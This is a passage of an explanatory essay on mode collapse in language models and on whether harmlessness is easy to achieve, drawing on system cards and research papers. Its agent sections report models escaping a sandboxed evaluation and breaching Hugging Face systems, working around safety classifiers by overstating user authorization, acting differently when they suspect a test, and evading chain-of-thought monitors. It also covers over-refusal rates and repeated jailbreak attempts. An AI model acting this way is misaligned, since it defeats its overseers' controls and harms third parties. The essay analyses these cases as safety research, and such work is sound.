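Speculative naming, a method that counts how often names are used, works better. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters' names. It then proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, and a program picks one set and fills in the placeholders. In the strictest version, the program rejects any set containing a name given to 2% or more of the characters in either the model's ordinary stories or the stories written so far. It then picks the remaining set with the highest stated probability.

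Picking among the five sets by their stated probabilities cut the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.8% before any counting, and the strict rule cut it further, to 0.4%. The placeholders alone can't explain this drop, because Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models when each model filled in its own placeholders directly. The study didn't test five sets without probabilities, so it can't show whether having five sets or stating probabilities made the difference.

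Counting did prevent a favourite from lasting. Without counting, one Qwen model named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories. Counting soon eliminated the name, though a less common favourite, Kaelen, replaced it.

Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Three readers who compared pairs of stories without knowing how each was generated showed no significant preference for or against it, but they judged only 44 pairs in all. The method also doesn't vary the plot, so two stories about lighthouse keepers with different names may still describe the same events.

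### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning on an adjusted reward can favour variety directly. GX-Chen and colleagues, who derived much of the theory of collapse under a KL penalty, proposed mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Developers set a score above which replies count as good enough. The good reply that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, and every rarer good reply y gets the same basic reward as the anchor plus a bonus:

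bonus(y) = β · log( π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(y) )

Suppose jokes A and D both earn a reward of 1, their reference probabilities are 0.40 and 0.12, and β is 0.1. Joke D's bonus is 0.1 × log(0.40/0.12), or 0.12. This offsets joke A's higher reference probability, so both jokes are equally likely at the optimum. Under the ordinary reward, joke A would stay 3.3 times as likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that propose molecules. The method depends heavily on where the threshold is set and on whether the scores near it are accurate. The bonus is largest for text with the lowest probability under the reference model, so a reward model that wrongly gives high scores to strange text would do more damage than usual.

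Sinha and colleagues proposed inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its current probability so that common answers don't gain probability faster than equally good rare ones. In their simplified setting, an answer's probability then stops growing when it equals the answer's share of the total reward. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, all the correct answers become equally likely.

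The result is less attractive with graded scores. If joke A scores 8 and the other four score 5 each, joke A gets a probability of 8/28, or 0.29, and each of the others gets 0.18. A mediocre joke is therefore more than half as likely as the best one. That suits someone who wants several jokes, but it makes the average joke worse.

Distribution-matching methods, such as DMPO, train the model to match a chosen spread of good answers instead of maximizing average reward. They can fail when the model cannot represent that spread, as in Dymetman's toy example, where most of the varied output was wrong.

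Developers can also change which comparisons the model learns from. Diverse preference optimization, by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues, selects pairs of replies by rarity as well as quality. If several coffee jokes are good enough, a rare one becomes the preferred reply, which works against raters' preference for familiar replies. But the result depends on how rarity is measured. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a finding that common diversity measures favour short texts, so a model trained on such a measure might learn to write shorter replies.

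All these methods require access to the model's weights, and developers have to repeat the training for each new version.

### Changing the examples

Since SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, more varied examples should lead to more varied outputs. PRISM, a training method developed by Xu and colleagues, applies this idea. (It is unrelated to the PRISM prompts about contested values.) For each prompt, several teacher models write candidate answers, and a program repeatedly picks the candidate that adds the most features not yet covered. For stories, the features are clusters of similar embeddings.

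The model trains on several different answers to the same prompt. Each time, software adds new small random numbers to the internal representation of certain special tokens in the prompt, and the model can learn to link different numbers to different answers. When it later writes a story, new random numbers steer it towards one story or another.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts.

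| Method | Average distance | Quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 30.2% | 36.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1% | 42.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9% | 43.7 |
| PRISM examples, no random numbers | 40.1% | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4% | 51.0 |

Verbalized sampling and PRISM produced about equally varied stories, but PRISM's scored almost 9 points higher for quality. Across both models and both collections, its lead in quality ranged from about 6 to 9 points. Most of the gain in variety appeared with the selected examples alone, while the random numbers mainly improved quality. It isn't obvious why random numbers make stories so much better, and the scores come from language models, so human readers need to confirm this result.

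Developers can train directly on human answers when enough of them exist. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four small models on real survey responses. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical collision ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on all three surveys. On programming problems, fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four models closer to the human level of variety. It raised variety in the Gemma models, which had shown mode collapse, and lowered it in the Qwen models, which had been over-dispersed.

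They also proved a limit on how far a model's variety can be from the target's. Let C be the probability that two independent replies match, P the target distribution and Q the model's. Then

|C(P) − C(Q)| ≤ √D(P ‖ Q)

For the five coffee jokes, the collision probability C(P) is about 0.27. If the forward divergence, which the usual SFT loss reduces, is 0.01, the model's collision probability must lie between about 0.17 and 0.37. As training brings the divergence to zero, the model's variety must converge to that of P.

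Training on a small dataset can reduce variety. The smaller Qwen model's survey answers were initially about as varied as people's, but after training on a small number of examples from one US survey, they matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. Variety recovered only with more data. Chance errors in a small sample tend to make a fitted distribution more concentrated, although the model's starting point can have the opposite effect.

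The main obstacle is finding suitable data. Surveys record thousands of answers to the same questions, but hardly anyone has collected thousands of independent answers to a request for a coffee joke. Matching an existing group of people also isn't always the goal. For example, a novelist may want plots that few people would think of.

### Keeping the variety of pre-training

More training examples can also reduce variety. When Springer and colleagues used more ordinary SFT data, their models wrote less varied stories, whereas more survey data made Skobelev and colleagues' models more human-like. These results are consistent, because SFT moves a model towards the spread of its examples. The survey data had the desired spread, which a general collection of model-written replies usually lacks.

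Springer and colleagues tried to separate what a reply is about from how the model writes it. Their method, annotation-anchored training, begins in pre-training. A language model labels each passage with short tags for features such as topic, location and the people involved, and the tags go in front of the passage. The model being trained learns to predict a very wide range of tags, followed by text that fits them.

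During SFT, each example consists of a prompt, the tags for its reply, and the reply. The loss includes the reply but almost none of the tags, so the model learns how to answer well without learning to favor the narrow range of subjects in the examples. When a user later asks for a story, the model first produces tags, such as Baghdad as the location, and then writes a story that matches them.

They measured variety by having another model label each story in eight ways, including genre, location and the main character's name, and averaging the entropy of the labels. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the base model and ordinary SFT the new method closed.

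| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The 85% figure comes from the largest of the three models, and the result for the middle one is much weaker. The method had little effect on other abilities. At 2.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. The method's varied stories also received higher automatic ratings than equally varied stories from the ordinary model. Still, one published example, in which crime soars and the medical field suddenly declines, is unusual but not especially good.

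Whoever trains the base model has to do the extra work. A 30-billion-parameter model had to write tags for the pre-training text, and the tags replaced some of that text. Applying only the later stage to a model with ordinary pre-training gave much less benefit, so the method can't easily restore variety to an existing model. Nobody has yet shown that it works for models hundreds of times larger, or after preference optimization and verifiable-reward training.

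### Hidden variety and lost variety

Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-trained models keep a lot of variety, which the right prompt can bring out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 models that training determines the loss of variety, and that changes made only when the model answers cannot repair it.

The two studies' experiments conflict less sharply than their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues compared requests for one reply with requests for five. Karouzos and colleagues still asked for a single answer when they suppressed one model's written reasoning, so their test gives little evidence of what the model would have produced if asked for a list.

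In a broader comparison, Springer and colleagues tested published base models and their instruction-tuned versions from two families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They prompted the tuned models for a single story, for a story based on ideas the model had first brainstormed, or for several different stories in one conversation. The last method helped most, but none of the three made the tuned models' stories as varied as the base models'.

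Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The only exception was Llama when it wrote several stories per conversation, which were about equally varied at every model size. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from verbalized sampling, since they have more variety to recover. Springer and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities in this test, so verbalized sampling might have closed somewhat more of the gap.

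A prompt can recover a useful part of the missing variety, a little over half in the Tülu 3 poems, but no published prompt has restored all of it. Users wouldn't want all of it, because some of the base model's variety consists of bad or irrelevant text.

A model's weights determine its replies to every prompt, so they can make joke A nearly certain when someone asks for one joke and still make jokes B to E likely when someone asks for five. Attributing the loss of variety to the weights therefore doesn't settle whether a different prompt could recover it.

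Springer and colleagues' method shows how training and inference can depend on each other. When they sampled the same trained 2.5-billion-parameter model without letting it produce tags first, its variety score fell from 8.30 to 7.01, barely above the 6.88 of ordinary SFT. Nearly all the variety that the training had preserved appeared only when the model chose a subject before writing.

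## Whether harmlessness has been easy to achieve

Whether harmlessness has been easy to achieve depends on what "harmless" means. The post-training that narrows a model's jokes and stories also teaches it to refuse requests for help with crimes. Some people conclude that making a model harmless was the easy part, since variety has proved hard to restore.

Developers have had very different results with harmlessness, depending on which of four senses is meant. A chatbot may be harmless only because it refuses everything, it may rarely do harm in ordinary use, or it may withstand deliberate misuse. If it can run programs and browse the web by itself, harmlessness also includes staying within the limits of its task.

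### The model that refuses everything

A programmer could write a one-line chatbot that answers every message with "I can't help with that." It would never help anyone build a weapon, but it would also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a joke about coffee. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures how often a model replies to harmful requests without facilitating the harm, and this chatbot would score 100% on that measure.

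A harmless rate therefore means little without the share of safe requests that the model declines. The one-line chatbot would score 100% on both. Its refusals might not even be harmless, since a person in a suicidal crisis needs a better reply than a stock apology.

### Helpful and harmless training

The first attempts to make language models both helpful and harmless looked promising. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two of them. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues prefaced a model's input with text describing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which made its output less toxic. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues used RLHF to train for helpfulness and harmlessness, and their model kept its useful abilities on standard tests.

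Helpfulness and harmlessness can still conflict over a single request. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door, and the model can't tell a locked-out tenant from a burglar. The reward is 1 for helping a tenant, −20 for helping a burglar, and 0 for refusing. If 10% of the people who ask are burglars, answering earns 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1 on average, so training favours refusal. If the rest of the conversation lowers the chance of a burglar to 1%, answering earns 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 on average, so training favours answering.

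Early assistants were often evasive, likely because a model that is bad at telling similar requests apart gets the most reward by refusing all of them. A stock refusal also works for every harmful prompt, whereas a careful partial answer has to be worked out each time and might contain a mistake. Over-refusal should therefore decline as models get better at judging what a user wants.

Less obviously, preference optimization can also make unsafe replies more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* points out that these methods specify only the difference between the preferred and the rejected reply. Suppose DPO raises the probability of a preferred refusal from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a rejected unsafe reply from 0.010 to 0.015. The loss falls because the refusal's probability has doubled while the unsafe reply's has grown by only half, even though the unsafe reply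 is now more likely than before.

### Ordinary use

A test of over-refusal needs safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, because hardly any model would refuse a question about knitting. If a parent asks which poisonous cleaning products to lock away, a crude model might refuse because of the word "poisonous".

Anthropic publishes the results of such tests in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The safe prompts in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages as the harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model helped with and the share of safe requests it refused. Anthropic tested each model alone and then on its website, claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes advice on safety.

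| Model | Harmful replies, alone | Over-refusals, alone | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 0.35% | 1.21% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 come from the Opus 5 card, published in July, and the others from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September.

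With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmful replies fell from about 53 in 1,000 to about 5, while its needless refusals rose from none to about 3. A model that refused at random would have to refuse 91% of all requests to match that reduction, so Fable 5.1 is very unlike the one-line chatbot. But every model in the table refused more safe requests with the system prompt than without it, so a small conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness remains.

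Some of the replies graded as harmful are borderline. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request but then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and notes that many of these replies discouraged drug use.

Small differences between models also deserve some caution. Fable 5's harmful-reply rate on claude.ai was 1.49% in the July card and 0.46% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the tests.

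According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's older safety tests had become relatively easy for its models, so it now uses difficult conversations based on real ones, chosen because existing models handled them badly. On these, Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety category. It also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental warnings.

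These results support the strongest argument that harmlessness is easy to achieve. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue that RLHF had already largely solved the problem of toxic replies to unsuspecting users. Before RLHF, the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" could lead GPT-3 to produce offensive stereotypes. They add that trained models can often recognize harmful uses their developers never considered, so nobody has to write a rule for each one.

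The same history also counts against calling harmlessness easy to achieve. Narayanan and colleagues write that GPT-3 was already good enough for many later uses of ChatGPT, such as writing homework essays. Such a product stayed off the market mainly because of its offensive output. Meta released its Galactica model a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Ordinary harmlessness looks easy now partly because developers found a method that works.

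Harmlessness also takes effort to maintain. When tested alone, Opus 5 helped with more harmful requests than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports another slight decline in harmlessness, again mainly on illegal drugs.

### Why a low rate is not zero

If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a service with ten million uses a day produces about 10,000 harmful replies a day. A user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

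The rates in the table don't apply to all messages, because every prompt in the harmful set asks for something harmful. If 1% of requests on claude.ai were harmful and another 1% were safe but sensitive, a million requests at Fable 5.1's rates would lead to about 47 harmful replies and 34 needless refusals. The 1% figures are only illustrative, but they show how ordinary chat can be very safe for the average user while a large service still produces harmful replies every day.

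Testing can't easily show that a failure rate is zero either. A model that fails on an average of three prompts in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test prompts without a failure. To rule out a rate of three in a million with the same confidence, a developer would need about a million prompts without a failure.

How much the remaining failures matter depends on the harm. A rude reply once in 10,000 conversations is a nuisance, but real help with a biological weapon at the same rate would be a disaster. The people who want such help will also keep trying after a refusal.

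### Deliberate misuse

OpenAI reports that, on one set of its adversarial cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a determined user can make many attempts. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, a user who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time.

The calculation is the same as for pass@k. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, so OpenAI also runs tests in which an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on these tests, against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it.

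Tests that use single requests can also miss weaknesses that appear in longer conversations. On Anthropic's child-safety tests, Opus 5 gave no harmful replies to single harmful requests. But when a simulated user steered the conversation over several turns, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 86% of cases. The claude.ai system prompt raised this to 99%.

Theory gives a reason to expect some failures. Wolf and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about how a model's good and bad behaviour combine, that if a bad behaviour has any probability of occurring, some prompt can bring it out. RLHF with a KL penalty leaves some of that probability in place even when fully optimized. The proof doesn't establish how much work an attacker would need in practice, and developers have concentrated on making attacks harder.

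Developers add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block some requests whatever the model would have said. Anthropic says the evidence suggests that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Outside testers later spent about 100 hours on Opus 5's safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to carry over readily to other tasks.

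The added safeguards also block legitimate work. The over-refusal rates in the table don't include these blocked requests because Anthropic ran those tests without the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, and they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests.

Even when the average is less than 5%, a few professions can be affected much more. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the classifiers of Fable 5.2, released in November, block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, and organizations can apply for access to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. But a biologist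 without that access still gets a less capable model for most research tasks, whatever her intentions.

The conflict also appears when models work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. In tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work but refused malicious requests least often.

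Narayanan and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse cannot stop well-funded attackers, because they can train their own model or pay someone to remove the restrictions from an open one. In their view, society has to protect the likely targets, such as software and social media, and refusals only deter casual misuse. Their argument is weaker where the best closed models can do things that no open model can, but that advantage lasts only until open models catch up. In this sense, harmlessness has been hard to achieve and remains incomplete.

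### Agents that act on their own

An agent can also do harm without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

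Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Testing whether the models refuse harmful requests would not have caught this failure, because the harm came from how they pursued the task, not from the task itself.

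The incident doesn't show how often a public product would behave this way. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and a section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

The Hugging Face breach shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to control its own agents in its own laboratory. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, the security news site CyberScoop reports, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

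Anthropic has found milder examples in its internal use. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, which could still mean up to 100 in every million. The model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

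Small risks also add up over long tasks. If an agent oversteps its limits in one in 1,000 actions, a 200-action task has an 18% chance of including at least one such action. An agent can also do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's bad reply has no effect until a person acts on it.

Newer models do much better on tests of this behaviour. Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could not be completed inside the sandbox, so a model that respected its limits had to leave them undone. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model used outside files or credentials.

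| Model | Release (2026) | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

A drop from 39% to 3.1% in five months is the best evidence that developers can solve this problem quickly once they concentrate on it. The remaining 3.1% is still about 56 of 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicions of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real work, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

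OpenAI reports similarly mixed results. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring software checks for problems. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

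The best argument that harmlessness is hard concerns models carrying out tasks, and it holds even if harmlessness in chat is easy. Refusing a harmful request requires recognizing it, which language models now do well. Acting harmlessly requires a model to give up on a task when every remaining way to finish it is forbidden, even though much of its training rewarded finishing. As models become more capable, they find more of those forbidden ways, and the tests that should detect the problem become less reliable.

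Developers' decisions fit this view. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public products for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

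## Whether mode collapse shows that usefulness is the harder aim

With the claude.ai system prompt, Anthropic's recent models helped with between about 0.5% and 1.5% of harmful requests. Meanwhile, nobody has restored all of a base model's variety to a post-trained model. These two facts suggest an argument that harmlessness is easy and usefulness is hard. No author seems to have published it in full, so the following four steps are a reconstruction rather than anyone's stated view:

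1. A model becomes harmless if it keeps to a few safe replies.
2. To be useful, it needs many good replies.
3. Training removes many of the good replies, and since 2022 nobody has managed to bring them all back.
4. Harmlessness is therefore easy, and usefulness is hard.

Narayanan and colleagues' view of toxic replies supports the claim that harmlessness is easy, but their history of ChatGPT counts against the claim that usefulness was the harder aim.

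### Forbidding and covering

The best support for the argument is that a model can be harmless just by leaving out harmful outputs, but it must include every good output to offer all the variety available. Suppose coffee joke C insults somebody and the other four are fine. A model that never tells joke C is harmless with coffee jokes. It can use any of the 15 possible selections from A, B, D and E (2⁴ − 1, excluding the empty one), but only the selection with all four offers all the variety available. With 20 harmless jokes, there would be 1,048,575 harmless selections, and still only one would include every joke.

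Mode collapse drops jokes from a selection. Losing even one joke makes a complete selection incomplete, but a harmless selection stays harmless however many it loses. By this reasoning, mode collapse reduces variety without reducing harmlessness.

A branch of learning theory has produced theorems about a similar difference. It began with *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which describes a game. An adversary secretly picks one infinite set of strings from a list of candidate sets and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, a generator must produce a new string. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single method succeeds for every such list. Their method stays inside the set by continually shrinking its range of outputs, which they compare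 to mode collapse.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator could also cover the whole set. They point out that validity alone is easy to achieve, because a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. They proved that for most lists of candidates, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, can't achieve both validity and full coverage.

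For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers. The secret set contains either every whole number, negative ones included, or only the numbers from some lower limit upwards. A generator that always names a larger positive number than any so far will never be wrong. To cover the set, it would also have to decide how far down to go. If −5 is the lowest number revealed so far, the limit may be −5, or there may be no limit and the adversary hasn't reached −6 yet. A generator that stops at the lowest number revealed will never cover the set of all whole numbers, while one that keeps going lower will be wrong whenever there is a limit.

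This difficulty disappears if the adversary must also reveal and label the numbers outside the set. The generator can then assume there is no limit until an excluded number appears, and afterwards stop just above the highest excluded one. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with negative examples, validity with full coverage is possible for every list. They suggest that feedback in post-training, which also marks some outputs as bad, could reduce hallucinations while limiting mode collapse. Their theory therefore gives no reason to think feedback must narrow a model.

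Full coverage is also an extreme demand. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) instead measures the fraction of valid strings that a generator produces. Existing methods could let this fraction fall to zero, and the paper gives one that keeps it above zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) reports that a valid generator can always reach one half if the strings are ranked and the fraction is taken over longer and longer stretches of the ranking. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary reveals strings at the same rate and can reveal about half of them before the generator produces them. Validity therefore never requires a severe loss of breadth by this measure.

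A stricter measure checks each region separately, as one might check whether a model that produces many metaphors produces any about sleep. By that measure, some lists of candidates do force a valid generator to leave very large regions almost empty.

In all these theorems, "valid" means correct, and a correct string can still be harmful. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, added a harmful set that can overlap with the valid one. The generator receives labelled examples from both sets and must produce new strings that are valid but not harmful. If there are only finitely many such strings, or none, it must output a special symbol. The three authors proved that this task is at least as hard as identifying the secret set exactly from examples, which is impossible in general.

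They also proved that a learner can't always identify the safe set, even with examples of harm. In the proof, every integer is valid. The harmful integers are the even ones from zero up, together with either all the negative integers or a finite (possibly empty) run of them starting at −1. Whenever the learner concludes that the run stops at −3, say, the adversary reveals that −4 is harmful too. If the learner ever stops drawing such conclusions, the adversary leaves the run where it is, and the learner never identifies the safe set. Otherwise, the run grows to include every negative integer, and the learner never settles on an answer.

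In this example, though, a generator could stay safe forever by naming only odd positive numbers, so narrowness does help. The problem arises with other lists, which have no such safe option.

| Task | Possible for every list of candidates? |
|---|---|
| Never output a harmful string, with no duty to output anything | Yes |
| Output new valid strings | Yes |
| Output about half of the valid strings, counted along a ranking | Yes |
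| Output all the unseen valid strings and nothing else | No |
| Output all the unseen valid strings and nothing else, given examples of invalid strings too | Yes |
| Output new strings that are valid and not harmful | No |

The reconstructed argument compares the first row with the fourth. An assistant that people would use has a task closer to the one in the last row, which is also impossible in general. These results show that avoiding harm is trivial only for a generator that need not produce any output. They describe what a generator can achieve with unlimited examples and computing power, so they don't measure how much work either aim takes in practice.

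### When the usual reply is the harmful one

The count of 15 harmless selections also depended on each joke being safe or unsafe regardless of the prompt. For most replies, safety depends on the prompt. "Yes, that should be fine" is a good answer to someone who wants to eat yesterday's bread but a dangerous one to someone about to mix bleach with ammonia. A collapsed model is harmless only if its usual reply to each prompt is safe for that prompt, and ensuring this requires the model to tell the prompts apart.

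Anastasopoulos and colleagues cite lawsuits and press reports alleging that chatbots, in long and emotionally intimate conversations, validated users' harmful thoughts and reinforced suicidal ideation. Nobody measured how varied the replies were in those cases, but a habit of agreeing with the user is a narrow behaviour that is dangerous in a few conversations, even though it is pleasant in most.

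Mode collapse also changes who gets hurt. Suppose two models each give dangerous answers to 1% of medical questions on average. The varied model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100 replies to any question, while the collapsed model gives one every time on one of every 100 questions. If 10,000 people ask about the dose of the same drug, about 100 get a dangerous answer from the varied model. With the collapsed model, either none of them do or all 10,000 do. A cautious user who gets a dangerous answer from the varied model and asks again will probably notice a contradiction, but the collapsed model will repeat the same answer.

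If the same two patterns of failure apply to harmful requests, the collapsed model resists attackers better. Someone who sends one harmful request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply from the varied model, but only a 1% chance from the collapsed one. Testers can also find the collapsed model's failures with a single sample per prompt. Narrowness can therefore make a model safer, provided that the reply it has narrowed to is safe.

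Training that reduces the variety of a model's replies doesn't by itself make the remaining replies safe. In a 2024 conference paper, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues examined several popular models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, emphasizing helpfulness rather than harmlessness. They found the models highly unsafe and noted that a perfectly helpful model would follow even the most malicious instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can remove much of a model's variety, so if low variety were enough to make a model harmless, fine-tuned models should be fairly safe even without safety examples.

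### What the loss of variety measures

Usefulness requires many good replies only for some uses, such as brainstorming. The same post-training that narrowed Olmo 3's range of replies made it far more useful for someone who needs one correct answer. Mode collapse can therefore show at most that one part of usefulness, the ability to give many good replies, is hard to keep.

It is also only partly true that the loss has resisted repair, since prompting and further training have each recovered some of the variety.

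Slow progress isn't good evidence of difficulty unless people have tried hard. Developers who choose β by asking raters to judge single answers will pick a value that suits users who need only one. If they showed raters three stories at a time from each model, they might choose a larger β and keep more variety. Companies pay for outside testers, classifiers and constant monitoring to prevent harm, but few would delay a release because their model repeats the same jokes. Harmlessness may look easier than usefulness partly because developers have worked on it more.

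Another problem with the argument is that much of the lost variety is unrelated to safety. Models' outputs also became less varied when researchers trained them for positive sentiment or correct mathematics without trying to make them harmless, so mode collapse can't be used to measure how much usefulness is lost to safety.

An experiment could measure this loss of variety directly. Researchers would train one copy of a base model only on judgements of helpfulness and another only on judgements of harmlessness, using the same number of comparisons and stopping both runs at the same KL divergence from the base model. They would then ask each model for coffee jokes, stories and other things that raise no safety issue, and compare how varied the outputs are. Public datasets already record the two kinds of judgement separately, but no published study seems to have made this comparison.

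Its result is hard to predict. Harmlessness training might affect only a small class of sensitive prompts and leave the jokes as varied as before, or it might make the model cautious on all prompts, which would fit Hamilton and Mimno's explanation of the lighthouse stories.

### Whether more variety makes a model less safe

If harmlessness depended on keeping to a few replies, restoring variety should make a model more harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this with verbalized sampling, their prompt that asks a model for several replies and the probability of each. They gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 353 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. The benchmark's automatic judge graded the replies. The last column converts the average refusal rates into numbers of prompts.

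| Prompting method | Refusal rate | Not refused, out of 353 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 98.22% | 6.3 |
| One reply per turn, over several turns | 98.60% | 4.9 |
| List of replies | 97.20% | 9.9 |
| Verbalized sampling | 97.45% | 9.0 |
| Verbalized sampling, with reasoning first | 97.81% | 7.7 |
| Verbalized sampling, over several turns | 97.91% | 7.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling doesn't compromise safety, but their figures are compatible with a small loss. The standard version let through about 43% more harmful prompts than asking for one reply. That is fewer than three extra prompts, and the difference of 0.77 percentage points is smaller than the reported spread of about 1.3. Asking for a plain list of replies did slightly worse, so any real effect may come from requesting several replies rather than from the probabilities. The prompts were also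 fixed in advance, and an attacker who used lists on purpose and adapted each request might get further.

The refusals became more varied. When someone asked for the quickest way to start a forest fire among California's redwoods, one refusal was a plain statement that the model couldn't help. Others were warnings that arson is illegal and extremely dangerous, or appeals to protect forests. A model can be both varied and harmless because there are many ways to decline a request and many good stories that hurt nobody.

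The drop in correctness from extra variety was slightly clearer. Zhang and colleagues also asked eight models questions with many right answers, such as the name of a US state. They measured coverage, the share of the right answers that appeared, and precision, the share of the replies that were right.

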